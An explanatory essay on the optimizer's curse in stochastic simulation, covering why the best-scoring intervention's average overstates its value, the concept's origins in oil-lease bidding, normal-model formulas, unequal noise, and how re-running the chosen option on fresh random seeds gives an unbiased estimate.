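# Why the best option in a noisy simulation looks better than it is, and how fresh random seeds and cross-validation correct the estimate

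## Choosing an intervention by running a simulator many times

A stochastic simulator is a computer model that can produce a different outcome on every run, even from the same starting conditions. The program draws random numbers to decide events such as whether a sick passenger infects the person in the next seat, or whether a driver sets out at 8:05 or 8:20. Planners use these models to compare interventions before trying any of them. They run the model several times for each intervention, average the outcomes and pick the intervention with the best average. If they then quote that average as the intervention's worth, their estimate will be too high on average, even if the model is perfect and nobody has made a mistake.

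In *SimTIO*, Li and Ke (2026) tested changes to signals, speed limits and routing on road networks from five US cities, using SUMO, a simulator that follows individual vehicles. For each city and each of three random sets of trips, they simulated the unmodified network, then up to seven candidate plans. They kept the plan that most reduced delay at ten bottlenecks, as long as it did not move too much congestion elsewhere.

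*Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) uses FluTE, an epidemic simulator, to choose among ways to contain influenza. Repeated runs of FluTE for the same strategy give a spread of epidemic sizes. The runs were heavy enough to need a computing cluster, so each additional run per strategy takes significant computing time.

Some newer simulations use language models to play the people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes simulated users who each receive a feed of 40 posts at each of 20 time steps. The experiment compared an unaltered control feed with four altered feeds, all meant to raise engagement with news. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), studies of simulated societies usually change something about the platform, then measure the effect over many runs.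 Many runs are necessary because language models add randomness of their own. In *CAMO*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat the models inside such a simulation as a random process whose workings nobody can see.

### Rollouts, seeds and scores

An *option* is one of the interventions being compared. The *baseline* is what happens with no intervention, simulated in the same way as the options. A *rollout* is one run of the simulator for one option, from start to outcome.

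A computer generates random numbers by starting from a single number, the *seed*, and computing a long sequence that behaves like a series of chance draws. Simulating the same option with the same seed gives exactly the same rollout. To get a different rollout of that option, a planner changes the seed.

An option's *simulated value* is the average outcome it would have over unlimited rollouts. The planner can't observe this number, so they estimate it with the option's *score*, the average over the rollouts actually run. The option's *real value* is the average outcome it would have in the world that the simulator imitates. If the simulator is wrong about that world, more rollouts will not correct the error. An option's *effect* is its value minus the baseline's.

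The score is an *unbiased* estimate of the simulated value. If the planner repeated the whole exercise many times with new seeds, some of the option's scores would be too high and others too low, but their average would approach the simulated value. An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. For example, the outcome of a single rollout is also unbiased, but it can be very far from the simulated value.

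How far off a score tends to be is the job of the *standard error*, the standard deviation of the score across those imagined repetitions. If single rollouts of an option have outcomes with standard deviation σ, and the planner averages n independent rollouts, then

standard error = σ / √n

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

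### Ten options and a baseline

Suppose a planner has ten options and a baseline, and runs 100 rollouts of each, 1,100 in all. Outcomes are measured in points, and higher is better. For every option, single rollouts have a standard deviation of 20 points, so each score, an average over 100 rollouts, has a standard error of 20 / √100 = 2 points. About two scores in three will land within 2 points of the simulated value, and about 95% within 4.

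Those scores are fairly noisy, but reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 4,400 rollouts, and reducing it to 0.2 points would take 110,000. Estimated effects are noisier still, because the baseline's score is noisy too. If the option and the baseline run on different seeds, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, so an option that truly adds 3 points is hard to tell from one that adds nothing.

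Now suppose that none of the ten options does anything. Each has a simulated value of 50, and so does the baseline, but the planner does not know this. The ten scores, put in order, might come out like this (the numbers are invented, but typical):

47.1, 48.3, 49.0, 49.4, 49.8, 50.3, 50.9, 51.4, 52.0, 53.2

The ten scores average 50.1 and scatter about as much as a standard error of 2 should produce, so nothing is wrong with any of them. The planner picks the *winner*, the option with the highest score, and reports that it is worth 53.2 points, roughly 3 more than doing nothing. If the planner repeats the exercise with new seeds, a different option will win nine times in ten. The new winner will almost certainly score above 50 too, because each option has an even chance of doing so and all ten fall short together only about once in 1,024 attempts.

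All ten scores are unbiased, yet the winner's score is biased. A score is unbiased for an option named before the rollouts, but the winner is whichever option scored highest, partly through luck. This can happen even when the options differ in true value. The essay *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that the average error disappears only if the estimates are certain to pick out the best option. It also suggests, half in jest, that the same mechanism explains why the checkout lane one chooses tends to be slower than it looked.

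### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The idea came out of the oil business. In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining won nearly everything it bid for at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and found that it had paid too much. AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, bases its account on the recollections of Ed Capen, who worked in the company's research department. To correct the problem, geologists, geophysicists and researchers each marked down the figures without knowing that the others were doing so, and the bids ended up so low that the company bought nothing. Bill Campbell and Bob Clapp then built a random simulation of the bidding, with 20,000 trials, and Atlantic used the resulting strategy from 1967. Capen, Clapp and Campbell published the reasoning in 1971, and the magazine credits their paper with the phrase "winner's curse".

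They claimed that the highest bidder for a tract tends to be a company that has overvalued it. So each company tends to win the tracts it overvalues and lose the ones it undervalues. Even if its estimates are right on average across all the tracts it bids for, they can be too high on average for the tracts it wins. A few years later, *On Competitive Bidding* tested this claim with a formal model, which supported it and extended it well beyond oil.

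The evidence that the oil companies overbid is firmer than the evidence that they lost money. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reviewed two studies of the Gulf leases from the 1950s and 1960s. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease across 1,223 leases, using a discount rate of 12.5%; 62% of the leases were dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau made different assumptions, including a real discount rate of 5%, and found that the firms would have made profits. But they also found that 12 of the 18 regular bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

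In 1974 the economist Keith Brown applied the argument about auctions to a single firm. If a firm considers many investment projects and adopts a few, the adopted ones will tend to earn less than projected, even when the projections are unbiased over the full set. Rasmusen (1992) explains in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* that projects with low estimates never go ahead, so the adopted projects lack the underestimates that would have offset the overestimates.

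Rasmusen also cites a 1987 survey of finance officers at Fortune 500 companies, in which 80% thought that revenue forecasts for proposed projects were overstated. From the explanations offered, 37% chose intent and 36% chose inexperience. The survey doesn't show how much of the overstatement came from selection. But selection would have produced overstated forecasts even if the forecasters were honest and experienced, so a company that blames its staff may be punishing them for a statistical effect.

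In 1984, Harrison and March named the tendency of outcomes to fall short of what the decision-maker expected *postdecision surprise*. According to Thaler, they showed that it arises in any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better its eventual hire will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

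Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Analysts estimate a value for each alternative, such as its expected net present value, and recommend the highest. Smith and Winkler showed that the chosen alternative should be expected to do worse than its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased, and argued that their own profession had not properly appreciated this. They suggested that the resulting disappointments may be one reason executives distrust such analyses. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites earlier work by Capen, Clapp and Campbell; Brown; and Harrison and March.

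"Winner's curse" therefore has two easily confused meanings. In an auction, many people estimate the value of one thing. Kagel and Levin's *Winner's Curse* describes the standard case, in which the oil under a tract is worth about the same to every bidder. Winning then suggests that a bidder's estimate was too high, because it was among the highest. Thaler reports a demonstration by Bazerman and Samuelson, who ran 48 sealed-bid auctions among MBA students for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13 and the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the winners overpaid on average even though the group underestimated the value.

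In the simulation setting, one person estimates the value of many things and has no rivals. The winner's curse here is the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its own simulated value, which Smith and Winkler call the optimizer's curse. The arithmetic is the same as in an auction, since both take the highest of several noisy numbers, but the consequences and remedies differ. A bidder who ignores the curse can lose money immediately, and the obvious defence, a lower bid, also reduces the chance of winning. Thaler distinguishes bidders who lose money from those who merely end up with less than they expected, and the planner is in the second, milder position. Picking the highest score is often still sensible, but believing that score can mislead the planner when deciding whether the intervention is worth its price.

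### Which option, how good it is, and how good the best one is

The planner's eleven scores seem to answer three questions at once:

1. Which option should the planner choose?
2. How good is the option the planner chose?
3. How good is the best of the ten options?

Suppose option F is truly the best, with a simulated value of 55, and option G is second at 54. By chance, G gets the highest score, 57, and is chosen. Choosing G has a *regret* of 1 point, the value of the best option minus the value of the chosen one. The score of 57 overestimates G's value by 3 points and the best option's value by 2.

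Ranking and selection is the field that studies how to make this choice. *A Review of Sequential Decision Making via Simulation* (2023) describes it as the approach for problems with few enough candidates, often under 100, to simulate them all and pick the best. Its procedures can guarantee a chosen probability of selecting the best option. One common form of the guarantee holds only if the best option leads the others by at least a margin called the indifference zone. With a margin of 2 points, the guarantee would not cover telling F from G, which is acceptable if the planner doesn't care about a one-point difference. Worst-case guarantees like this can also require more rollouts than the planner can run. Even a 95% guarantee of picking the best option does not ensure that the estimate of 57 reported for it is accurate.

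The chosen option's value is the easiest of the three to estimate without bias, because the planner can run that option again on seeds that had no part in the choice. The best option's value is harder to estimate, because the planner does not know which option that is. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* summarizes work on this problem by Hado van Hasselt, a reinforcement learning researcher, who concluded that no method of estimating the best option's value is good in every case. Methods that separate choosing from scoring can instead underestimate it.

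Which number matters depends on the decision. A health ministry about to pay for G needs to know the value of G. If the ministry is deciding whether to spend another month refining these ten options or to look for an eleventh, it needs to know the value of the best of the ten.

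## Why the winner's score is too high, and by how much

In the example of options F and G, the winning score was 3 points above the chosen option's true value and 2 points above the best option's true value. The difference between these two errors always equals the regret, which is 1 point here.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the same problem in randomized experiments, where a manager tries several treatments on customers and adopts the best performer. They call the score minus the chosen option's own value the *selective* winner's curse, and the score minus the best option's value the *global* winner's curse. The score cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so in every experiment

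(score − winner's own value) − (score − best option's value) = regret

The planner bears G, so the winner's curse that matters here is the average of the selective version. Regret depends only on which option the planner picked, so a correction that lowers the quoted number without changing the choice can't reduce regret.

### Two proofs

Regret is never negative, because no option is worth more than the best one. So, by the identity, the winner's score overstates the winner's own value by at least as much as it overstates the best option's value. To prove the winner's curse, it is therefore enough to show that the winner's score is, on average, at least as high as the best option's value.

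Suppose the planner repeats the whole exercise many times with new seeds. Each time, the winner's score is at least as high as F's score, because the winner has the highest score of all. F's score is unbiased, so it averages F's simulated value of 55. The winner's score must therefore average at least 55. In general,

average of the highest score ≥ highest of the average scores

Berman and colleagues get this from Jensen's inequality, a general result about convex functions, of which the maximum is one.

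This proves Smith and Winkler's theorem that the estimate of the chosen alternative will on average equal or exceed its true value. The proof doesn't need the errors to be normal, equally large or independent. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good alternatives, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If both are worth 50 and each independently scores either 48 or 52, at least one will score 52 three times in four, so the highest score averages 51. If the two scores always rose and fell together, the highest score would average 50, with no upward bias.

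The inequality does not show how far above 55 the winner's score tends to land. For that it helps to use a decomposition from *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), which in the planner's terms is

winner's score = best option's value + the largest of (luck − shortfall)

An option's luck is its score minus its value, and its shortfall is the best option's value minus its own. G had 3 points of luck and a shortfall of 1, so the highest score was 55 + 3 − 1 = 57. An option 10 points behind F would almost never affect the highest score, because it would need more than 10 points of luck and the standard error is only 2 points.

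The second proof considers the luck of a single option, given that it won. If the other nine scores are fixed and the highest is 53, an option worth 50 wins only if its luck exceeds 3 points. Its luck averages zero over all repetitions, but the average over the repetitions it wins must be positive, because it wins only when its luck is large enough. The same is true for any option and any rival score, provided that the option's luck is independent of its rivals' scores.

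With normal errors and a standard error of 2, an option worth 50 beats a rival score of 53 about 7% of the time, and its winning scores are 3.9 points too high on average. Against the same rival score, an option worth 53 wins half the time, with winning scores 1.6 points too high on average, and one worth 56 wins 93% of the time, with winning scores 0.3 points too high on average. So even the best option is overrated when it wins, but a mediocre winner is overrated far more. The inequality proof doesn't establish this difference because it only concerns the average over all winners, but it still holds when the errors are correlated.

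### When every option is equally good

The ten worthless options in the example each have a simulated value of 50. Arbuzov (2026) notes in *Decision System Engineering* that when options are equally good and have equal noise, the one with the largest error wins. Arbuzov also points out that an estimator who is exactly right beats nine competitors only if all nine err low, which happens about once in 500 contests. By the same arithmetic, an option whose score is 4 points too high wins 81% of the time.

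Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the distribution of the winning score. The highest of k independent scores is below x only if all k scores are. If each score is below x with probability F(x), all k are with probability F(x)^k. Differentiating gives the probability density of the winning score, which is the density of an ordinary score multiplied by k × F(x)^(k−1). With ten options, this multiplier is greater than 1 for scores above about 51.5 points. Those scores are more common among winners than among options in general, up to ten times as common at the very top, and lower scores are less common.

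Let m(k) be the average of the highest of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For three draws it is 3/(2√π), or 0.85. This is Smith and Winkler's case of three alternatives that are all worth exactly zero, where the decision-maker should expect to overstate the chosen one by 85% of a standard error. With four alternatives it is 103%, and with ten it is 154%. The planner has ten options and a standard error of 2 points, so the winner's score will be too high by

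1.54 × 2 = 3.08 points

on average. The winning score of 53.2 in the invented list was therefore about what the planner should have expected.

The problem gets a little worse if the planner adopts the winner only when it beats the baseline, because the baseline's bad luck then counts as well. If the winner's lead over the baseline counts as zero whenever the baseline scores higher, the lead equals the highest of all eleven scores minus the baseline's score, and it averages 1.59 × 2 = 3.17 points. But the winner beats the baseline only ten times in eleven, so when it does, its apparent effect averages 3.17 × 11/10 = 3.49 points, all of it due to luck.

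### The best of K seeds

Equally good options occur in practice in machine learning. Many training methods use random numbers, so training the same model on the same data with another seed gives slightly different predictions. A researcher who trains with several seeds and reports the best result is in the same position as the planner with ten worthless options, with the seeds as the options.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect on 1,965 two-class classification datasets. Roth scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Roth trained random forests, which combine many randomized decision trees, and compared the best AUC across K seeds with the average.

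| Seeds tried (K) | Best minus average AUC, measured | 0.0105 × m(K) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Roth's fitted curve, which grows with the logarithm of K, fits very well. The normal calculation also fits (right-hand column), with only one adjustable number, a spread of 0.0105 AUC between seeds. The two curves separate slowly beyond the tested range. At 1,000 seeds, the logarithmic curve gives 0.037 and the normal one 0.034. Logistic regression, which trains without randomness, showed no inflation for any number of seeds.

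The shape of this growth is more certain than its size. In a separate experiment, Roth found that the best of ten seeds inflated AUC by 0.045, almost three times the figure in the table. The inflation also depends on the size of the dataset. It was 0.137 with 50 rows and 0.059 with 2,000. Roth attributes this to noise shrinking with the square root of the number of rows, but that rule predicts an inflation of about 0.022 at 2,000 rows. At 5,000 rows the inflation was only 0.007, but Roth measured that on a different and smaller group of datasets, so the change of group may explain some of the sudden drop. Roth also assumes that all seeds have the same underlying accuracy, and so counts the whole inflation as luck.

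### When the options differ

Usually some interventions are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real, and the planner wants to know how much.

Suppose the options' simulated values follow a normal distribution with average 50 and standard deviation τ (tau). Each option's score is its simulated value plus an independent normal error. The standard deviation of this error, s, is the standard error, and it is the same for every option. In the example, τ and s are both 2 points.

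Start with the winner's score. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²), here √8 or 2.83 points. The highest of k scores is then on average

50 + m(k) × √(τ² + s²)

With ten options this is 50 + 1.54 × 2.83 = 54.35.

Now for what the winner is worth. Let λ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the options:

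λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Arbuzov calls this the reliability of the scores. For normal distributions, an option that scores x points above 50 is worth, on average, λx points above 50. The winner is no exception. Its victory depends only on the scores, and once the planner knows an option's own score, the rivals' scores carry no further information about its value. In the example λ is one half, so the winner's lead of 4.35 is half real and half luck, and the winner is worth 52.18 on average. The overstatement is the other half:

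overstatement = (1 − λ) × m(k) × √(τ² + s²) = m(k) × s² / √(τ² + s²)

which here is 2.18 points. If τ is zero, this becomes m(k) × s, the formula for worthless options. Arbuzov gives the same result in a slightly different form.

The best option's value is the highest of ten draws with standard deviation 2, so it averages 50 + 1.54 × 2 = 53.08. The regret is 3.08 − 2.18 = 0.90 points, and the winner's score exceeds the best option's value by 4.35 − 3.08 = 1.27 points. The identity holds apart from rounding, since 2.18 − 1.27 = 0.91.

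So the planner would announce a gain of 4.35 points over doing nothing and get 2.18. If the intervention cost the equivalent of 3 points, the planner would be recommending a net loss. Choosing by score was still worthwhile, since an option picked at random would have added nothing on average.

### What makes the overstatement larger or smaller

More options make it larger, but slowly. The table keeps 100 rollouts per option, so the standard error stays at 2 points.

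| Options | m(k) | Overstatement if all are worthless | Overstatement if τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.69 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 2.18 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4.09 | 2.89 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.02 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.48 | 4.58 |

With τ = 2, the right-hand column also gives the winner's true effect, because half of the winner's lead is real and half is luck. Going from 10 options to 100 raises the winner's true effect from 2.18 to 3.55 points and the score the planner reports from 4.35 to 7.09. A wider search therefore finds better interventions but also produces larger overestimates.

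More rollouts per option make the overstatement smaller, and they help much more when the options' true values differ. The next table covers ten options with τ = 2 and gives scores and values as points above 50.

| Rollouts per option | Standard error | Winner's score | Winner's value | Overstatement | Regret | Overstatement if all are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 6.88 | 1.38 | 5.51 | 1.70 | 6.16 |
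| 100 | 2 | 4.35 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 3.08 |
| 400 | 1 | 3.44 | 2.75 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 1.54 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 3.17 | 2.99 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

If the options are all worthless, quadrupling the rollouts only halves the overstatement. If their true values differ, going from 100 rollouts to 400 cuts it by a factor of about 3, and from 400 to 1,600 by almost 4. Extra rollouts then make each score less noisy and also make noise less likely to decide the winner.

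In Roth's data, the winner's lead also shifts from luck to real differences as the dataset grows. In another experiment, a researcher picks the best of ten model configurations by test score and compares it with one picked at random. At about 2,000 rows, the winner led by 0.040 AUC, and Roth attributes roughly 90% of that lead to luck. At 10,000 rows the lead was almost the same, 0.039, but luck accounted for only about 10%, because some configurations really were better. Roth obtained this split by subtracting the inflation from picking seeds, so the unexplained drop in that inflation between 2,000 and 5,000 rows also affects the split.

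Overstatement and regret respond differently to the spread of true effects, τ. With ten options and a standard error of 2, as before, the overstatement falls from 3.08 to 2.18, 1.38 and 0.60 as τ goes from 0 to 2, 4 and 10 points. Regret starts at zero, because no choice between identical options can be wrong. It peaks at about 0.9 points when τ is roughly 0.8 of the standard error, then falls to 0.3 by τ = 10. The winner's score is therefore most misleading when the options are identical and the choice between them doesn't matter. This is a problem mainly for a planner who is deciding whether to intervene at all.

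Smith and Winkler also considered three alternatives whose true values are evenly spaced instead of randomly spread. With gaps of one standard error, a planner picks the best option 73% of the time and overstates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard errors on average. With gaps of two standard errors, the planner picks the best option 92% of the time but still overstates the chosen option's value by 0.21 standard errors on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives these overstatements in place of the original paper's 0.22 and 0.05, which came from an error in the simulation model.

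#### Heavy tails

All these figures assume normal distributions. This is often reasonable for the scores, since an average of 100 rollouts tends to be close to normal even if single rollouts are not. The assumption fails when rare, extreme rollouts account for most of the variance.

For instance, suppose that each rollout of ten identical options returns 50, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning 632 points more. The standard deviation of a rollout is still 20 and the standard error of an option's score is still 2, but the winner's score is about 3.7 points too high on average, compared with 3.1 under the normal formula. If the rare event is instead a disaster that lowers the return by 632 points, the winner's score is only 0.6 points too high on average. This small bias isn't reassuring, because the disaster never occurs in the 100 rollouts of about 90% of the options, and the winner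 is practically certain to be one of them. The planner will therefore almost certainly adopt an option without having seen its worst outcome.

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), expects long tails in the errors to make the curse larger and long tails in the true effects to make it smaller. The example supports the claim about errors only if the long tail points upwards. The claim about true effects follows from the decomposition into luck and shortfall. If one intervention is far better than the rest, luck rarely makes up for its rivals' large shortfalls, so it wins with a nearly unbiased score.

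### When some options are noisier than others

So far the curse has affected the planner's estimate more than the choice. When all options have equal noise and there is no prior reason to expect more from one than another, the option with the highest score also has the highest expected value. An option's expected value is 50 + λ × (score − 50). Since λ is the same for every option, the formula moves all the scores towards 50 without changing their order.

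Some options are often noisier than others, however. An aggressive intervention might work brilliantly in some rollouts and backfire in others, while a cautious one gives much the same result each time. With the same number of rollouts, the aggressive option has a larger standard error, so it is more likely to get a very high score. It is just as likely to get a very low one, but only the highest score is selected. Arbuzov lists this mechanism as an explanation for why small units fill both ends of a ranking.

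A reader's comment under the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes an extreme case with ten boxes of gold coins. One box contains 50 coins and is correctly labelled 50. The other nine contain 45 each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. These labels came out as 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who takes the box labelled 60 gets 45 coins. The label is 15 higher than what that box contains and 10 higher than what the best box contains, and the regret is the difference, 5 coins. Choosing a worse box this way is common, because at least one of the nine labels will exceed 50 about 94% of the time.

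titotal simulated a less extreme version, with 30 charitable interventions whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. When the estimates of all 30 had errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. But it belonged to the truly best intervention slightly more than half the time, so choosing by estimate still made sense.

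titotal then gave 15 of the interventions errors four times as large, and called them speculative and the others grounded. The two groups were equally good on average. Over ten thousand simulations, the highest estimate belonged to a speculative intervention 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. Investing in the top grounded intervention saved nearly twice as many lives as investing in the top intervention overall.

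The normal formula, applied to each group of 15 separately, explains this:

| Group | Standard deviation of errors | λ | Average top estimate | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 50 | 0.8 | 194 | 155 |
| Speculative | 200 | 0.2 | 388 | 78 |

A speculative estimate has to be four times as high as a grounded one to be worth the same, because the two groups have different values of λ. The best-looking speculative intervention has an estimate only twice as high as the best-looking grounded one, so it is actually half as good. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction uses this difference in λ, so it can change which option ranks first as well as lower the winner's score.

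If reliability varies enough from one option to another, the top performer can predictably be the wrong choice, according to a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu cited in a forum discussion, *The optimizer's curse and wrong way reductions*. A planner who runs all options on the same simulator can check how much the noise differs by estimating each option's standard error from the spread of its rollouts.

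The shape of the noise matters too. In *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022) studied a decision-maker who knows how noisy each score is but nothing about the options' values. They measured each rule by its average regret under the least favourable set of values. By this measure, picking the highest score can have arbitrarily many times the regret of the best possible rule, even with two options and unbiased errors.

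For example, suppose one option's score is usually somewhat too low and, very rarely, enormously too high. Its errors average zero, but in almost every exercise its low score leads the planner to pass it over. Adding a fixed bonus to its score would avoid most of these mistakes. Mahdian and colleagues propose a rule of this sort, which adjusts each score by an amount that depends only on that option's own noise.

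If every option's errors are symmetric, the adjustment is zero, and picking the highest score keeps regret within a constant factor of the best possible, however unequal the noise. This guarantee can still allow large losses, because the proven factor is 24 for two options and 57,000 in general. It is also consistent with titotal's result, where the errors were symmetric but picking the highest estimate led to a choice about half as good as the best grounded one.

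## Re-running the chosen option with fresh seeds

Whatever rule the planner uses to pick an option, the option's original score is too high on average. The simplest way to correct this is to run the option again on seeds that had no influence on the choice and report the new result instead.

A planner with a simulator can easily get more data by running it again with new seeds. A manager who tests treatments on real customers must either recruit more customers or divide the existing ones into a group for choosing a treatment and a group for estimating its effect. Berman and colleagues point out that dividing them removes the winner's curse but widens the interval around the estimate, and the manager may pick the wrong treatment because the group for choosing is smaller.

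### The procedure

1. Run the selection rollouts and choose an option by any rule.
2. Freeze the choice. Write down the option, a set of unused seeds and the number of rollouts before running any of them.
3. Run the chosen option and the baseline on those seeds. These are the held-out rollouts.
4. Report the difference between the two new averages, with its interval, however it turns out.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a search for reward functions that help learning agents. Metoyer fixed even more in advance, posting the code, the rule for picking the winner and all the later tests in a public repository before the search began. Each stage had its own seeds: 1000–1035 and 3000–3035 for the search, 1900–1909 and 3900–3909 for re-running the finalists, and 2000–2019 for the final evaluation.

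Researchers use a similar method to compare search algorithms on simulators. In *Comparing the Finite-Time Performance of Simulation-Optimization Algorithms* (2017), each algorithm ran 30 times on every problem. Each solution it recommended along the way was then simulated 30 more times, in runs independent of those that had led the algorithm to it.

In the example with ten worthless options, the winner scored 53.2. Suppose the planner runs 100 fresh rollouts of the winner and 100 of the baseline, and gets averages of 49.4 and 50.3 (again, invented numbers). The estimated effect is −0.9 points. As before, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.83 points, so the 95% interval is −0.9 ± 5.5 (1.96 × 2.83), or −6.4 to 4.6.

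This check takes only 200 rollouts, against 1,100 for the selection, because the nine losing options need no more runs. But the interval is wide. When the options' true values had a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's effect averaged 2.18 points, less than one standard error of the fresh estimate. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take about 3,100 rollouts each for the winner and the baseline. Berman and colleagues warn that a corrected estimate can be so noisy that a manager can no longer tell whether the winner is worth adopting.

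### Why the estimate is unbiased

For each option j from 1 to 10, let e_j be its effect, and let H_j be the difference the planner would measure between option j and the baseline on the held-out seeds. The planner computes H_j only for the chosen option, but it is defined for all ten.

For an option named in advance, H_j averages e_j, because it is the difference between two unbiased averages. Now consider only those repetitions of the exercise in which the planner chose option j. The choice depended on the selection rollouts, and the held-out seeds are independent of those. So the fact that option j won carries no information about whether the held-out seeds will be lucky for it. Therefore

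average of H_j when the planner chose j = average of H_j over all repetitions = e_j

Since this is true for every option, the estimate is unbiased for whichever one the planner chose.

Only the left-hand equality needs independence. That equality fails for the old scores because the planner used them to make the choice. The option with a true value of 50 had to beat a rival score of 53 to be chosen, so its winning scores were 3.9 points too high on average. On fresh seeds it averages 50.

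The proof holds however the planner chose the option, whether they took the highest score, the cheapest of the top three or the one a minister prefers. They can also use the selection results to decide how many held-out rollouts to run, as long as they fix the number before seeing any of those rollouts. The winner and the baseline can share seeds with each other, since the difference between their averages is unbiased whether or not the averages are independent.

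The fresh score can still be higher than the old one. If all ten options are worthless and the planner uses 100 rollouts for every score, the fresh score is an eleventh draw from the same distribution as the first ten, so it beats all of them one time in eleven. If a single re-run matches or improves on the old score, that is therefore only weak evidence that the winner's curse didn't inflate it.

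### What the fresh estimate measures

The procedure estimates the chosen option's simulated effect, not the value of the best option, which is higher by the regret. In the example with a spread of 2 points, the fresh score averages 52.18, while the value of the best of the ten options averages 53.08. A planner who uses the fresh score to decide whether these ten options are worth refining will be slightly too pessimistic.

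The re-run also doesn't estimate the option's value in the real world. If the simulated drivers obey a speed limit that real drivers would ignore, they will obey it on the fresh seeds too.

The proof also applies only to averages, and a planner may care more about the bad outcomes. Conditional value-at-risk, a common measure of these, is the average outcome over the worst share of rollouts, such as the worst tenth. *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs* (van Beesten, Koning and Morton, 2024) showed that the usual estimate of such measures tends to be too optimistic, even for an option fixed in advance.

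With ten fresh rollouts, the worst tenth is just the lowest one. If outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 20 points, the lowest of ten rollouts is on average 30.8 points below the mean. The true average of the worst tenth is 35.1 points below it, so the option looks 4.3 points safer than it is. This bias arises because choosing the cut-off for the worst tenth is itself a small optimisation, and the estimate uses the same rollouts to choose the cut-off and to average the outcomes beyond it. Van Beesten and colleagues find the cut-off on one set of rollouts and compute the average on another, independent set. Their estimate errs on the cautious side, by an amount that shrinks to zero as the set used for the cut-off grows.

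### How planners lose the guarantee

It is easy to reuse seeds from the selection stage by accident, because many programs start from the same default seed each time. A planner who asks for another 100 rollouts may get the original 100 again, in which case the winner will score exactly 53.2 again. This looks like confirmation but adds no new information. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of repetition in a language model trained several times with different seeds. One seed gave an unusually high result, and it gave the same result three weeks later, after changes to the code.

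Reusing even some of the selection seeds inflates the estimate. If 30 of the planner's 100 evaluation seeds come from the selection stage, the estimate keeps 30% of the winner's luck, which is 0.9 points when all the options are worthless. Software can prevent this by reserving separate blocks of random numbers for separate purposes. Eckman, Henderson and Shashaani (2023), in *SimOpt*, describe a testbed for search algorithms that divides its random-number generator into streams, with two further levels of subdivision.

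Luck can bias the baseline's score too. Suppose the planner re-runs the winner only if it beat the baseline, and compares the winner's new score with the baseline's old one. A baseline that was beaten tends to have been unlucky. With ten worthless options, its old score is 0.3 points too low on average in those cases, so the estimated effect is 0.3 points too high.

Pooling the old and new rollouts doubles the sample, but if the planner averages the winner's 100 selection rollouts with 100 fresh ones, half of the overestimate from selection remains. When all the options are worthless, the pooled score is 1.54 points too high on average, and the reported standard error of 1.41 points doesn't include this bias. Pooling can still give a more accurate estimate. With a spread of 2 points between the options, the pooled score typically misses the winner's value by 1.7 points, compared with 2.0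 for the fresh score alone. But the pooled score's errors are mostly overestimates, and its reported interval doesn't account for that.

A planner who switches to the runner-up after a poor result is using the held-out rollouts to select an option. Suppose both options are worth exactly 50, the same as the baseline, and the planner knows only the baseline's value. They run 100 fresh rollouts of the winner and keep it if it scores above 50. Otherwise, they run 100 fresh rollouts of the runner-up and report its score. The reported score is 0.8 points too high on average.

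The bias comes from the exercises in which the planner kept the winner, because they kept it only when its fresh score was above 50, and such scores average 51.6. The runner-up's score is unbiased because it comes from its own unused seeds. If the planner instead keeps going down the list until some option scores above 50, every reported score is selected in the same way as the winner's.

Switching may well be right, since the fresh rollouts are evidence about which option is better. But whichever option the planner then chooses, it needs a third batch of seeds for an unbiased estimate of that option's value.

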